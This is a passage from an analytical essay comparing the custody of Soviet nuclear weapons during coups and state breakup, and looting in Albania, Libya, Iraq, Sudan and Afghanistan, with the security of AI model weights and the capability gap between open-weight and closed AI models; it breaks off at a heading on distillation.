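On 18 August 1991, hardliners including the defence minister and the head of the KGB isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Foros, cutting his telephone lines at 4:32 p.m. Gorbachev had a Cheget with him, a portable console for authorising a nuclear launch. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had one too, and Sokov believes that their consoles gained full powers once the president had been out of contact for long enough. The next day an officer collected Gorbachev's console and flew it to Moscow. Gorbachev regained control after about 73 hours.

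On the morning of 19 August the plotters used what they had taken to put the nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, recalled that staff of the 12th Directorate loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft, something he had never seen before, and that crews received envelopes with arming codes and targets. The head of the air force openly opposed the coup but could not stop the order, which had bypassed him.

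No weapon went missing in those three days. The custodians followed orders, as soldiers are supposed to, but the orders came from men who were overthrowing the government. Such discipline protects weapons from thieves but not from a usurper who controls the chain of command.

Analysts disagree about whether the plotters could have started a war. Sokov thinks they could have ordered a launch if the warning system had reported an attack, but is unsure about other circumstances. Pauly and Sagan find it plausible that the plotters could have launched on their own. De Andreis and Calogero write that the chief of the general staff may have had access to all three consoles for a day or two, even though having three was meant to keep launch authority out of one person's hands.

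The scheme needed only three people: the head of the KGB, who controlled the president's bodyguards and telephones, and the two military chiefs, who controlled the command system. Within months Gorbachev and Yeltsin had taken both the bodyguards and government communications away from the KGB. As far as Sokov knows, they did not change the launch system.

### The breakup and the last tactical weapons

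When Gorbachev resigned in December, he handed his nuclear console to Yeltsin, and hardly anyone in Russia questioned the transfer. Control of the weapons in the other republics was harder to settle. A CIA list published by the National Security Archive shows 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, and Ukraine and Belarus also still had tactical weapons. The new states put the nuclear forces under a joint command that was supposed to answer to four presidents, but in Sokov's view it was not accountable to any of them in practice.

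The states had agreed in December to move all tactical weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992. In February the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, ordered a halt, officially because Russia had not let Ukraine watch the weapons being destroyed. De Andreis and Calogero report that Ukraine gave in to foreign pressure, above all from the US secretary of state, and resumed shipments in mid-April. The last weapons left in early May, almost two months ahead of schedule.

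Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who ran Ukraine's military intelligence at the time, had wanted to keep the warheads. He told RFE/RL that civilian officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a large depot, objected to the removal, and that there was a similar confrontation at Sambir. The officers handed over the weapons anyway, because parts of the military hierarchy still answered to Moscow and their superiors told them the leadership had agreed. Skipalskiy remembers the removal being halted for only two weeks, which is shorter than the dates in other accounts imply.

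The strategic weapons took longer, and some of their custodians changed sides. By mid-February, about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Others refused, and the Associated Press reports that the pilots of a whole squadron of combat jets flew them to Russia because they would not take the Ukrainian oath. In May, the staff of two warhead depots at air bases swore the oath, and Ukraine gained physical control of some nuclear weapons, but not the codes to arm them.

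Because Ukraine lacked the codes, Russian missile experts thought it would need nine months to take operational control. A Ukrainian military study also concluded that this was possible but advised against it, because Ukraine could not afford the industry needed to make and maintain warheads. In a 1994 paper published by the National Security Archive, a Russian official argued that Moscow could stop asking for the warheads, because they had a permitted life of 12 years and Ukraine would soon be paying to have them taken away. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in December 1994, in return for money and security assurances.

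Warheads in Ukraine thus passed from one government's guards to another's, and no gang took control of them in between. Sokov considers the motivation of military personnel the strongest defence in a political upheaval. Money probably helped. In the first quarter of 1992, Russian military spending ran 60 to 65 percent over its allocation, and no other part of the budget overran. Even so, some officers had to drive taxis.

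Soldiers who hold a state's most valuable weapons can also make demands. In January 1992, a conference of officers summoned the leaders of the new states, and Yeltsin and the president of Kazakhstan came. The following month, a spokesman for the officers' organisation warned that the military would act on its own if the leaders ignored its demands.

Feaver thinks the episode mainly supports pessimists about nuclear control. He argues that small mistakes had large effects. For example, the joint command apparently sent Ukraine by accident a copy of a cable ordering troops in Russia to swear loyalty to Russia, which fed the quarrel over the weapons. He also notes that by autumn 1991 the Soviet government no longer believed it could order warheads out of a republic that wanted to keep them, as it had done across most of the country a year earlier.

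The Soviet case is good evidence about a mostly peaceful breakup but much weaker evidence about a violent one. In September 1991 the CIA judged Soviet nuclear controls generally adequate unless a major crisis occurred, such as a country-wide civil war. Fighting broke out in several republics but never across Russia, where most of the warheads were.

### Overfilled depots and the suitcase bombs

The army moved the warheads quickly, which caused disorder. Sokov writes that crews often sent warheads to whichever depot was closest or had room. Some depots exceeded their safety limits and had trouble controlling temperature and humidity. This problem lasted about 15 years. Active and retired officers told interviewers that the bookkeeping was often substandard, and apparently nobody checked the records against the weapons until 1996.

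That check began because of Alexander Lebed, a retired general who was briefly secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1996. Lebed had heard that separatists in Russia's breakaway region of Chechnya had small nuclear devices, and he set up a commission to count the portable ones. In 1997 he announced that it had found only 48 of 132. Later he gave other totals, at one point between 100 and 500. Alexei Yablokov, an environmental campaigner, then said there had been 700 and that the KGB had held them, so they would not appear in the army's records.

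The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reviewed the public evidence in 2002 and concluded that such bombs probably existed, although at 30 kilograms or more they were too heavy to be called "suitcase" bombs. It rejected the KGB theory because the KGB's special forces trained to free hostages and had no use for nuclear demolition charges. It also thought Lebed's story was probably untrue.

The commission's chairman, Vladimir Denisov, had said he could account for the devices kept in Russia before the breakup but not for any left in other republics. Lebed's successors disbanded the commission before it finished. The Center thought a loss in the republics unlikely. Most of the weapons had left while they were still well guarded, and suspicion between Russia and Ukraine improved the accounting. From March 1992, officials from both countries together checked the serial number of every warhead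 leaving Ukraine against the logs in Moscow. The risk was greater in Russia, where depots were crowded and poorly fenced. The Center was not confident that anyone would have noticed a theft there in the early 1990s.

Even a stolen device would not have stayed dangerous for long. The head of the 12th Directorate said that small weapons needed new components every few months. By 2002, a bomb stolen ten years earlier would have missed about 20 services and might not have exploded.

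Two later statements support the Center's view. In 2004 Denisov announced that the count was complete and the records matched the weapons, and Dvorkin told the Associated Press that he knew people who had recounted the weapons in the depots after Lebed spoke and found nothing missing. Sokov sees no reason to doubt Denisov and thinks the original gap arose because crews had put weapons wherever there was space and neglected the paperwork.

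All these assurances come from Russian officials, and outsiders could not check them. The independent evidence is that nobody has used a stolen warhead or shown that they have one. The Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev told the US government in 1993 that he had some, but could not support the claim. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, argues that terrorists with a bomb would probably have used it as soon as they could. That is persuasive about terrorists, but a government might prefer to take a stolen warhead apart quietly and study it.

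### Two earlier close calls

France nearly lost a nuclear device to its own generals. On the night of 21 April 1961, officers opposed to Algerian independence seized Algiers while a team at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, was preparing a nuclear test. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Bruno Tertrais reconstructs what followed. President Charles de Gaulle ordered the test to go ahead quickly. Maurice Challe, a leader of the revolt, telephoned the general in charge, Jean Thiry, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels. Thiry gave a vague answer and hesitated, by some accounts for a day. The engineers sent the armed convoy to the test tower empty and moved the device's core in a small Citroën. On the morning of 25 April, Thiry's team set off the device in poor weather, and it released only about 5 percent of the planned energy.

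Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk, since the rebels had no plan to capture it and could not have used it as a weapon without the equipment in the tower. De Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. Pauly and Sagan are less reassured, because the outcome depended on one wavering general's decision.

In China, the country's leader, Mao Zedong, encouraged the disorder himself. During the Cultural Revolution he set young radicals known as Red Guards against officials, and staff at the main nuclear weapons plant, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions. In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and the head of the weapons programme had it intercepted. In February, radicals from the plant joined the occupation of a local newspaper, and soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking the building. On 5 March the prime minister,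 Zhou Enlai, imposed martial law on the province and sent the army into the plant, three months before China tested its first hydrogen bomb.

Mark Stokes, who tells this history, thinks it helps explain why China later moved its central warhead store to tunnels in a remote mountain range and still keeps most warheads away from missile units. He also warns that no physical security can protect an arsenal from chaos at the top of the government.

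### Warheads compared with model weights

An AI company is more like the uranium plant at Podolsk than a warhead depot. A warhead could sit in its bunker for years because nobody needed it in peacetime. Model weights earn money only while chips are using them to answer customers, which they do around the clock, and engineers need access to them to keep the service running and build the next version. Smirnov's job likewise required him to handle uranium every day. The Soviet state owned both the plant and the depots, so public ownership alone cannot explain why uranium was stolen from the plant while warheads apparently were not stolen from the depots.

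The staff also differ. The 12th Directorate's officers were under oath, could go to prison for leaving their posts, and often lived inside the guarded perimeter. AI engineers are civilians who can resign, and in a crisis many would have the money and job offers to move abroad. A company could copy the Soviet practice of separating guards from users by ensuring that nobody who runs a model can export its weights without someone else's approval. Encryption keys can provide some of the protection that coded locks gave warheads.

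Companies' one clear advantage is that they can withdraw faster. Sokov's main lesson from Baku is that the only sure protection is to remove weapons before events get out of hand. The Soviet army needed bombers, trains and more than two years to do this. A company can delete its copy of the weights at a threatened data centre in minutes if the network still works and the people at the site cooperate, and it loses nothing because it has other copies. But it cannot be certain that nobody copied the weights first.

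The largest difference between warheads and model weights is how hard it is to know whether any have been stolen. It took eight years to settle whether Lebed's bombs were missing, and officials could do so only because each bomb was a numbered object. A stolen warhead is missing from the inventory, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Only access logs and network records might reveal the theft, and someone has to be at work to read them. The claim that no Soviet warhead was lost rests on a count, and an AI company could never claim with the same confidence that none of its weights had been stolen. A stolen file also doesn't need new parts every six months, although newer models will gradually make it less valuable.

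Feaver's argument about symbols also applies poorly to model weights, at least for now. Nuclear weapons had been a sign of great-power status for decades, which is partly why politicians in Kyiv and Moscow competed for them. Holding the weights of a country's best model is not yet seen as proof of governing it. A faction in a civil war might therefore leave an AI company alone, but it would also have less reason to pay the company's guards.

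A government at war might change much of this by taking closer control of the laboratories. It could post soldiers at the data centres, vet the staff, cut off foreign customers and move the weights to a few military sites. Models would then be kept much more like warheads. China did something similar when it sent the army into its weapons plant. Governments also have some practice with AI models, since the US military already runs commercial ones on its classified networks.

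The success of any effort to concentrate model weights under guard would depend on when it started. The Soviet Union began pulling back its tactical weapons almost two years before it dissolved, and it already had the directorate, depots and trained guards. A government that waited for a war would have to create the equivalents while fighting. It would have even less chance in a sudden breakup or a severe epidemic, when its soldiers might be unpaid, ill or unsure whom to obey. It could not send them to data centres in other countries at all. Concentrating the weights would also mean that fewer people would have to betray the government for it to lose control of them, just as three men were enough to take Gorbachev's nuclear console.

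The Soviet army gave up little in peacetime by emptying its depots in Azerbaijan early, but a company that deletes its models from a data centre stops serving the customers who depend on it. The company therefore has a reason to wait until the danger is obvious, and by then the staff who would have to delete the files may have left.

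## The case that looters gain little: weapons, laboratories and data centres in collapsed states

If the staff leave before deleting anything, whoever enters next gets the machines and perhaps the files, but may not be able to use them. Looters in collapsed states have dumped uranium to take the drums it was stored in and sold precision equipment as scrap metal. This record is the best reason to expect less harm from a collapse than the Soviet thefts suggest, although several cases suggest otherwise. The argument comes from research on nuclear and biological weapons, and applying it to AI models is an inference.

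### Skill that thieves cannot carry off

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes its definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information in words or symbols, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words, perhaps because nobody can. A newcomer has to learn it beside someone who has it, or by trial and error.

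The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi even suggest that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if designers stopped working and trained no successors.

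Looters can carry away only a few of the things that Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists as necessary for a country to build a nuclear bomb. His list, which is incomplete, includes fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result.

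In one way, biological weapons resemble AI models more than uranium does, because microbes, like files, are easy to multiply. Even so, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that intangible factors held programmes back. Much depended on how well scientists shared knowledge and learned from one another. The same problems affected small efforts, such as South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Secrecy made these problems worse, since people in hiding can't freely ask for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book also covers the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and the essay *Book review* describes all five as having yielded little.

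Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not expect AI to remove the barrier. She argued that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to a George Mason University summary (2024). AI models have become far more capable since January 2024, so this part of the argument is dated.

One experiment counts against the theory. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about bomb design, gave them only unclassified information, and asked them to design a credible weapon. They succeeded, which is further than published knowledge should have taken them if weapon design depended entirely on hands-on experience. But their design was only on paper, and they never had to machine plutonium. They were also trained physicists with salaries,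 working inside a functioning laboratory.

The theory mostly concerns making things. Making a rifle takes skill in metalwork, but using one does not, which is why looting did arm people in Albania and Libya.

### Albania and Libya: when looting armed people

In 1997, riots spread across Albania when pyramid schemes holding many people's savings collapsed. Looters took 549,775 weapons, more than 839 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosives from state arsenals, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Unburying guns from Albania's past*. That is roughly one weapon for every six Albanians. GICHD, a demining organisation in Geneva, describes the looters as groups of people and criminal gangs. Some of the material in the depots was dangerous to handle, and an explosion at one depot, at Qafe Shtame, killed 23 people that year.

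Albania never recovered most of the guns looted in 1997. By 2005 collection campaigns had brought in nearly 223,000, about 41 percent of the number looted. Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues (2009) give lower figures in *Ready or Not?*, with 524,226 looted and 201,365 collected, or 38 percent. They also note that nobody knows how many illicit guns Albanians owned before 1997, so some people may have handed in an older gun and kept the looted one.

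War broke out in neighbouring Kosovo in 1998 between Serbian forces and the ethnic Albanian rebels of the Kosovo Liberation Army. BBC World Service's *Interview with an arms smuggler* describes how smugglers bought Albanian rifles and ammunition and arranged for carriers to take them north across the border. Traffickers also moved weapons through Macedonia and hid some of them in dumps there, according to IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth*. Within about a year, guns from government depots were on sale for a foreign war, and the people who traded and carried them had needed little expertise.

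In Libya in 2011, rebels and looters emptied the depots of Muammar Gaddafi's army as his government fell. Tuareg fighters from Mali, some of whom had served Gaddafi for years, drove home across the Sahara with machine guns and other heavy weapons. They were a greater threat than such fighters would have been twenty years earlier. In January 2012 they began a rebellion and, together with Islamist groups, took the whole of northern Mali within about three months. The weapons were not the only cause, because Mali's army was weak and overthrew its own government in March.

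Libya's weapons were more complicated than Albania's rifles, but these looters were soldiers who already knew how to use them and travelled in the same trucks as the weapons.

### Iraq in 2003, and the cobalt in Mosul

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq, the IAEA kept several hundred tonnes of uranium under seal near Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. The guards left in April 2003, and people from nearby villages broke in. Many wanted the drums, which they emptied of uranium compounds and used at home for water and food, at some risk to their health. American troops later bought drums back. When IAEA inspectors returned in June, they found little of the uranium missing. All of it was natural or low-enriched, so a thief would have needed an enrichment plant to make a bomb.

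Thieves also stripped Iraq's weapons factories of precision machine tools. The IAEA told the UN Security Council in 2004 that satellite images showed whole buildings had been dismantled. UN inspectors found missile engines from Iraq in a Rotterdam scrapyard, where they were worth only their value as metal. But only part of the missing equipment turned up in scrapyards. In 2005 Sami al-Araji, Iraq's deputy minister of industry, said crews had arrived with cranes and lorries and knew what they wanted. If so, some of the tools may have gone to workshops that could use them, and those buyers would have had no reason to disclose their purchases.

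The explosives from Al Qaqaa, a military complex south of Baghdad, are the hardest case for the argument that looters gain little. In October 2004 the Iraqi government reported that more than 300 tonnes of high explosives had disappeared from the site after the fall of Baghdad. The IAEA had sealed some of them because they can detonate a nuclear weapon. Nobody in Iraq had a nuclear weapon, but insurgents were making roadside bombs, which they could do without physicists. American officials disputed when the explosives left the site, and nobody has publicly established where they went.

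In 2014, Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, where two disused radiotherapy machines were in storage. They contained cobalt-60, an intensely radioactive metal that a bomber could have used to contaminate part of a city. Iraqi forces found the machines intact when they retook the area in 2017. The group may not have known what it had, or may have known that anyone who opened the shielding without proper equipment could receive a fatal dose. Ignorance is a poor safeguard because a single conversation can end it, whereas the risk of a fatal dose deters even people who know what they have found.

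Islamic State was technically ambitious. It recruited Iraqi scientists who helped it make crude mustard gas, a chemical weapon from the First World War. Looters who stay for an afternoon can't find the specialists they need, but an armed group may be able to if it holds a city for years, pays wages and can threaten people's families.

### Khartoum: who could turn the data centres back on

Sudan provides the closest precedent for an armed group seizing computers. In April 2023 war began between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation. On 6 December the RSF took the Sudatel Data Centre in Khartoum, the capital. According to Sudatel's *Data Center*, the building has four rooms with nearly 1,000 servers in each. Its customers included the interior ministry, the civil registry and several banks.

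The RSF released a video in which people who said they worked at the site praised the force for protecting it. Mohamed Hasan, an IT expert quoted in Dabanga's *RSF seize Sudan telecoms, data safety in question*, thought the RSF could not necessarily read the data just because it held the building, since only authorised employees had access. Hasan also warned that stored information was hard to erase without physically destroying the equipment. The owners therefore could not easily put the data out of the RSF's reach.

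By February 2024 the RSF held the main Khartoum data centres of all three big telecom companies, Zain, MTN and Sudatel's Sudani. On 4 February its soldiers raided the companies' main switches with their own technicians and ordered the engineers at gunpoint to cut off the whole country, according to a civil society statement on allAfrica. Four industry sources gave a similar account in Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024), saying that soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur, the western region under RSF control. An RSF source denied any involvement in the blackout.

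In an interview reported in Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*, Zain's managing director, El Fateh Orwa, said the captors only had to shut down the generators to cut the service. Restoring it required Zain's technicians to return to the controls, and every delay would make the restart harder. The RSF had let them work normally for most of the previous ten months, and in September 2023 it had allowed Zain's engineers to repair the network in Nyala, a city in Darfur. Although the RSF held the buildings by force, it depended on Zain's staff for a working network.

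The owners, meanwhile, rebuilt elsewhere. Sudani set up a new data centre in Port Sudan, on the coast, and service returned to much of the army-held north and east after about two weeks. Internet Society's *Telcos Struggle to Restore Mobile Coverage Two Months After Internet Blackout* (2024) reported in April that MTN's network was still down across the country. Dabanga's *Sudan police 'tackle vehicle thefts' after restoration of electronic data system* reported a police statement that every civil registry system had been recovered. A Sudani executive told CGTN (2026) that the company's damage exceeded $70 million, but that its core data centre was working again.

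The RSF used the data centres to put pressure on its enemies. Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan allow the bypass of regulations* (2024) suggests that controlling them might also have let it tap phone traffic or demand money from the operators. These accounts contain no evidence that the RSF read the banks' or the ministry's records, but such evidence would be hard to find, because a group could quietly copy the disks and find someone to decode them.

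### Afghanistan: the same captor with different results

The Taliban gained more than any of these looters because it took over a state. The Islamist movement captured the Afghan capital, Kabul, on 15 August 2021. Its loot included at least 78 aircraft, over 40,000 vehicles and more than 300,000 weapons, according to a US count reported by Amu TV. The simpler equipment has lasted. CBS News' *25 years after Sept. 11 attacks, Taliban rules Afghanistan again* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Taliban forces were patrolling Kabul in American armoured vehicles and carrying American weapons.

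Aircraft need far more upkeep, and the Afghan Air Force had struggled to provide it even before the defeat. It was not expected to manage alone until at least 2030. When the United States withdrew its maintenance contractors in May 2021, the air force still had its aircraft but could fly fewer of them, according to SIGAR (2023), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction.

The Taliban also captured handheld devices that American troops had used to record fingerprints, iris scans and personal details. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* cites two US military officers who said each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person had worked for. Other experts thought the devices were of limited use because most of the data was on distant servers, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In Biometric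 Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan*, a special forces veteran thought the Taliban might be unable to get into the devices without outside resources, which Pakistan could supply.

William Graves, a chief engineer at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that wiping software had erased a biometric database of 8.5 million records before the American pullout from Afghanistan (*High-tech US-made Afghanistan databases fall into Taliban's hands*, 2021). A separate payroll system held details of more than 700,000 soldiers and police, and only authorised users could open it. Someone telephoned contractors who had built it and summoned them to the Defence Ministry; one went into hiding and moved every day. A former government adviser later told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to the system a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans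 had taken the servers out of the country.

At another company, the Taliban detained two senior employees to force it to keep a captured system running, and the company refused. The case illustrates the tacit-knowledge argument, because the Taliban had the equipment but still needed people who could run it. It also shows that a company's employees can be in danger when a captor needs specialists.

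It is uncertain how much the Taliban learned from the data. They held one former commander for 12 days, scanned his eyes and fingers, and told him they would kill him if they confirmed that he had been in the military. They found no match. But six judges told Human Rights Watch that they believed the Taliban were using the Supreme Court's payroll records to find them. One said that armed men had gone to her mother's home, whose address was only in that system. Fox News reported a 2023 finding by the US inspector general that the Taliban were using fingerprint and gun records to hunt down people who had worked with the American government.

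The national identity card system, by contrast, works. The Taliban inherited the office that ran it, with its computers, records and procedures. Card production stopped at the takeover, but the same statistics authority issued about 340,000 cards between September and December 2021 (Radio Pakistan, *Afghanistan*, 2022). It later announced a total of more than 15 million, nearly nine million of them issued since the Taliban's return (Amu TV, *Taliban claim distribution of over 15 million electronic ID cards*). *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* (McConvey, 2026) gives the latest figure, 18.3 million.

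A leak from Britain's Ministry of Defence was even easier to exploit, because anyone can read a list of names. The list, leaked in 2022, identified over 18,000 Afghans who had worked with British forces. *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, from the European Union's asylum agency, describes a survey of 350 affected Afghans. Of these, 21 reported that relatives had died because of the leak, 28 reported the same of former colleagues, and 99 had received direct death threats. The link between the leak and the deaths is unproven, since the Taliban had other ways to find people and the British defence secretary said in July 2025 that he had no information on any such killings.

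### Which loot worked without its specialists

| What people took | Who took it | Skill needed to use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian rifles | Crowds and gangs | Little | Guns kept at home or sold to Kosovo |
| Libyan heavy weapons | Fighters returning to Mali | Military training, which they had | Rebellion in northern Mali |
| Uranium at Tuwaitha | Villagers | An entire nuclear programme | Drums used at home |
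| Iraqi precision equipment | Probably organised crews, at least in part | Skilled machinists and a workshop | Some scrapped, the rest unknown |
| Cobalt-60 in Mosul | Islamic State | Safe handling of a lethal source | Never used |
| Khartoum data centres | RSF | None to stop them, company engineers to run them | National blackout |
| Afghan army and police payroll | Taliban | Authorised users and maintenance staff | Probably no access |
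| Afghan identity system | Taliban | Existing office and staff | Millions of new cards |

Being organised helped looters less than one might expect. A crew with cranes can remove a machine tool that villagers would leave behind, but it still needs a workshop or a buyer. The RSF and the Taliban were disciplined enough to hold buildings for months, yet both had to look for technicians. Whether looters had people who knew the equipment explains their results better than how organised they were. It explains why the Taliban could issue identity cards but apparently could not open the payroll, although the payroll servers may have been gone.

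These cases, like the arrests of nuclear smugglers, probably make thieves look less capable than they were. A blackout or an abandoned drum is easy to report, but a government that bought an Iraqi machine tool or decoded a Sudanese disk would keep quiet about it.

### A weights file and a server rack

Model weights are closer to explicit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi define it, because anyone with the file can copy it perfectly. Training a frontier model takes much tacit skill, but the developer's staff have done that work by the time the file exists. A thief could not train the next version but would not need to, just as an Albanian with a looted rifle did not need to know how to build an arms factory. In this respect a finished model is more like the rifle than the uranium at Tuwaitha.

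Unlike a rifle, however, a model must be set up on suitable chips by someone who knows how before it can be used. This skill is much less rare than bomb design, because engineers all over the world practise it legally on open-weight models. A looter without the skill can also send the file to someone who has it, which would be impossible with a drum of uranium. This makes the Iraqi and Sudanese cases much less reassuring.

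Encryption can stop a captor from using the weights. If the people who control the keys have fled, the captor has the equipment but must look for authorised users, as the Taliban seem to have done with the payroll. An unencrypted copy on an engineer's laptop is more like the British list, because the captor can read it without a key. Much therefore depends on whether the last employees leave the file encrypted.

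What looters gain also depends on who they are. Villagers at a data centre would probably take the copper cable and the generators, and might unknowingly destroy the site's only copy of the model weights. An employee would recognise the file immediately. The cases of crowds carrying off drums are therefore weak evidence about insiders such as Smirnov, who knew exactly what he was taking.

A rack of AI servers, like the aircraft and the machine tools, is hard for looters to use. It needs steady electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians, and its makers may be able to disable it remotely. Thieves could still break it up and sell the chips to someone with a working data centre, so an organised crew with a buyer would gain much more than a crowd.

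An armed group that leaves the rack where it is can switch off a service other people depend on, as the RSF could in Khartoum, without knowing anything about AI. Sudani's move to Port Sudan suggests that this power fades as the owners rebuild. An AI company that already had copies of its model elsewhere would need only spare chips to replace the lost service.

The outcome would be different if a new government took over a data centre as the Taliban took over the identity card office, with the power on and the staff still coming to work. The government would then have the weights, the machines and the people who know how to run them.

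## The case that theft would change little because open models already exist

A government that captured a working data centre with its staff would gain only what the captured model could do beyond the models anyone can download. In late 2026 that difference was small. By one measure, the best open-weight model was three months behind the best closed model on sale. A militia or criminal group with suitable hardware could therefore have nearly the best AI in the world without stealing it, and it would matter much less whether the guards at an AI company stayed at their posts.

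### Resilience instead of secrecy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument that governments cannot keep capable AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call attempts to do so nonproliferation, a term that covers export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights.

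Narayanan and Kapoor think enforcement of AI licences would fail because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a state or a rich company can easily pay for training. Criminals would ignore the licences, and inspectors would have more data centres to watch each year as better methods and cheaper hardware let more people build a model of a given ability.

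Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard AI chips like enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent of uranium in AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain. They expect rival states to match the best AI models within months. They accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but doubt that these stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Chips are a bottleneck for training new models, but restricting them does not remove models that people have already downloaded.

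As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments and companies would guard against hacking by using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and by paying people who report software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have been better than human experts at finding flaws for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. To guard against biological attack, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic biology products and governments would track dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker stole the model or downloaded an open one.

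The 2025 essay mentions theft only briefly, listing the theft of a closed model's weights and the release of an open-weight model as two ways an ability could suddenly spread. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a society relying on secrecy is brittle because one leak defeats the secrecy. They do not claim that such a theft would be harmless.

Neither essay discusses state collapse, and a collapse would weaken the argument. Resilience needs a government that can fund defences, coordinate agencies and warn hospitals about new attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that even the US federal government is not known for doing this well. A government that cannot pay its police would do none of it, so resilience would protect people in the failed state much less than people in countries that still function.

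Defenders of open weights add that the benefits are large. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Some benefits are for security. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

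### The leading open models and how far they trail

In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The leading American one was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. In October the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Most of the supply is Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key releases from January 2025 to August 2026, nine of them from Chinese companies. The other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

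Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Progress Index, a common scale on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models from different years. For each open model, Raschka found the first day that a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

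Most other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the testing organisation METR. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry reports Epoch AI's figure for the same ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

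| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Open models trailed by four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten where they were secret. A likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores more than ability. If so, some of the shorter estimates understate the lag.

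All these lags are also measured from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief inside one of those companies could take such a model.

According to Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. When a closed model has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a person 12 hours, an open one has the same chance with a job of about seven hours. A thief would notice the difference, but someone without access to the closed model could often get the same work done by dividing it into smaller pieces.

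### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

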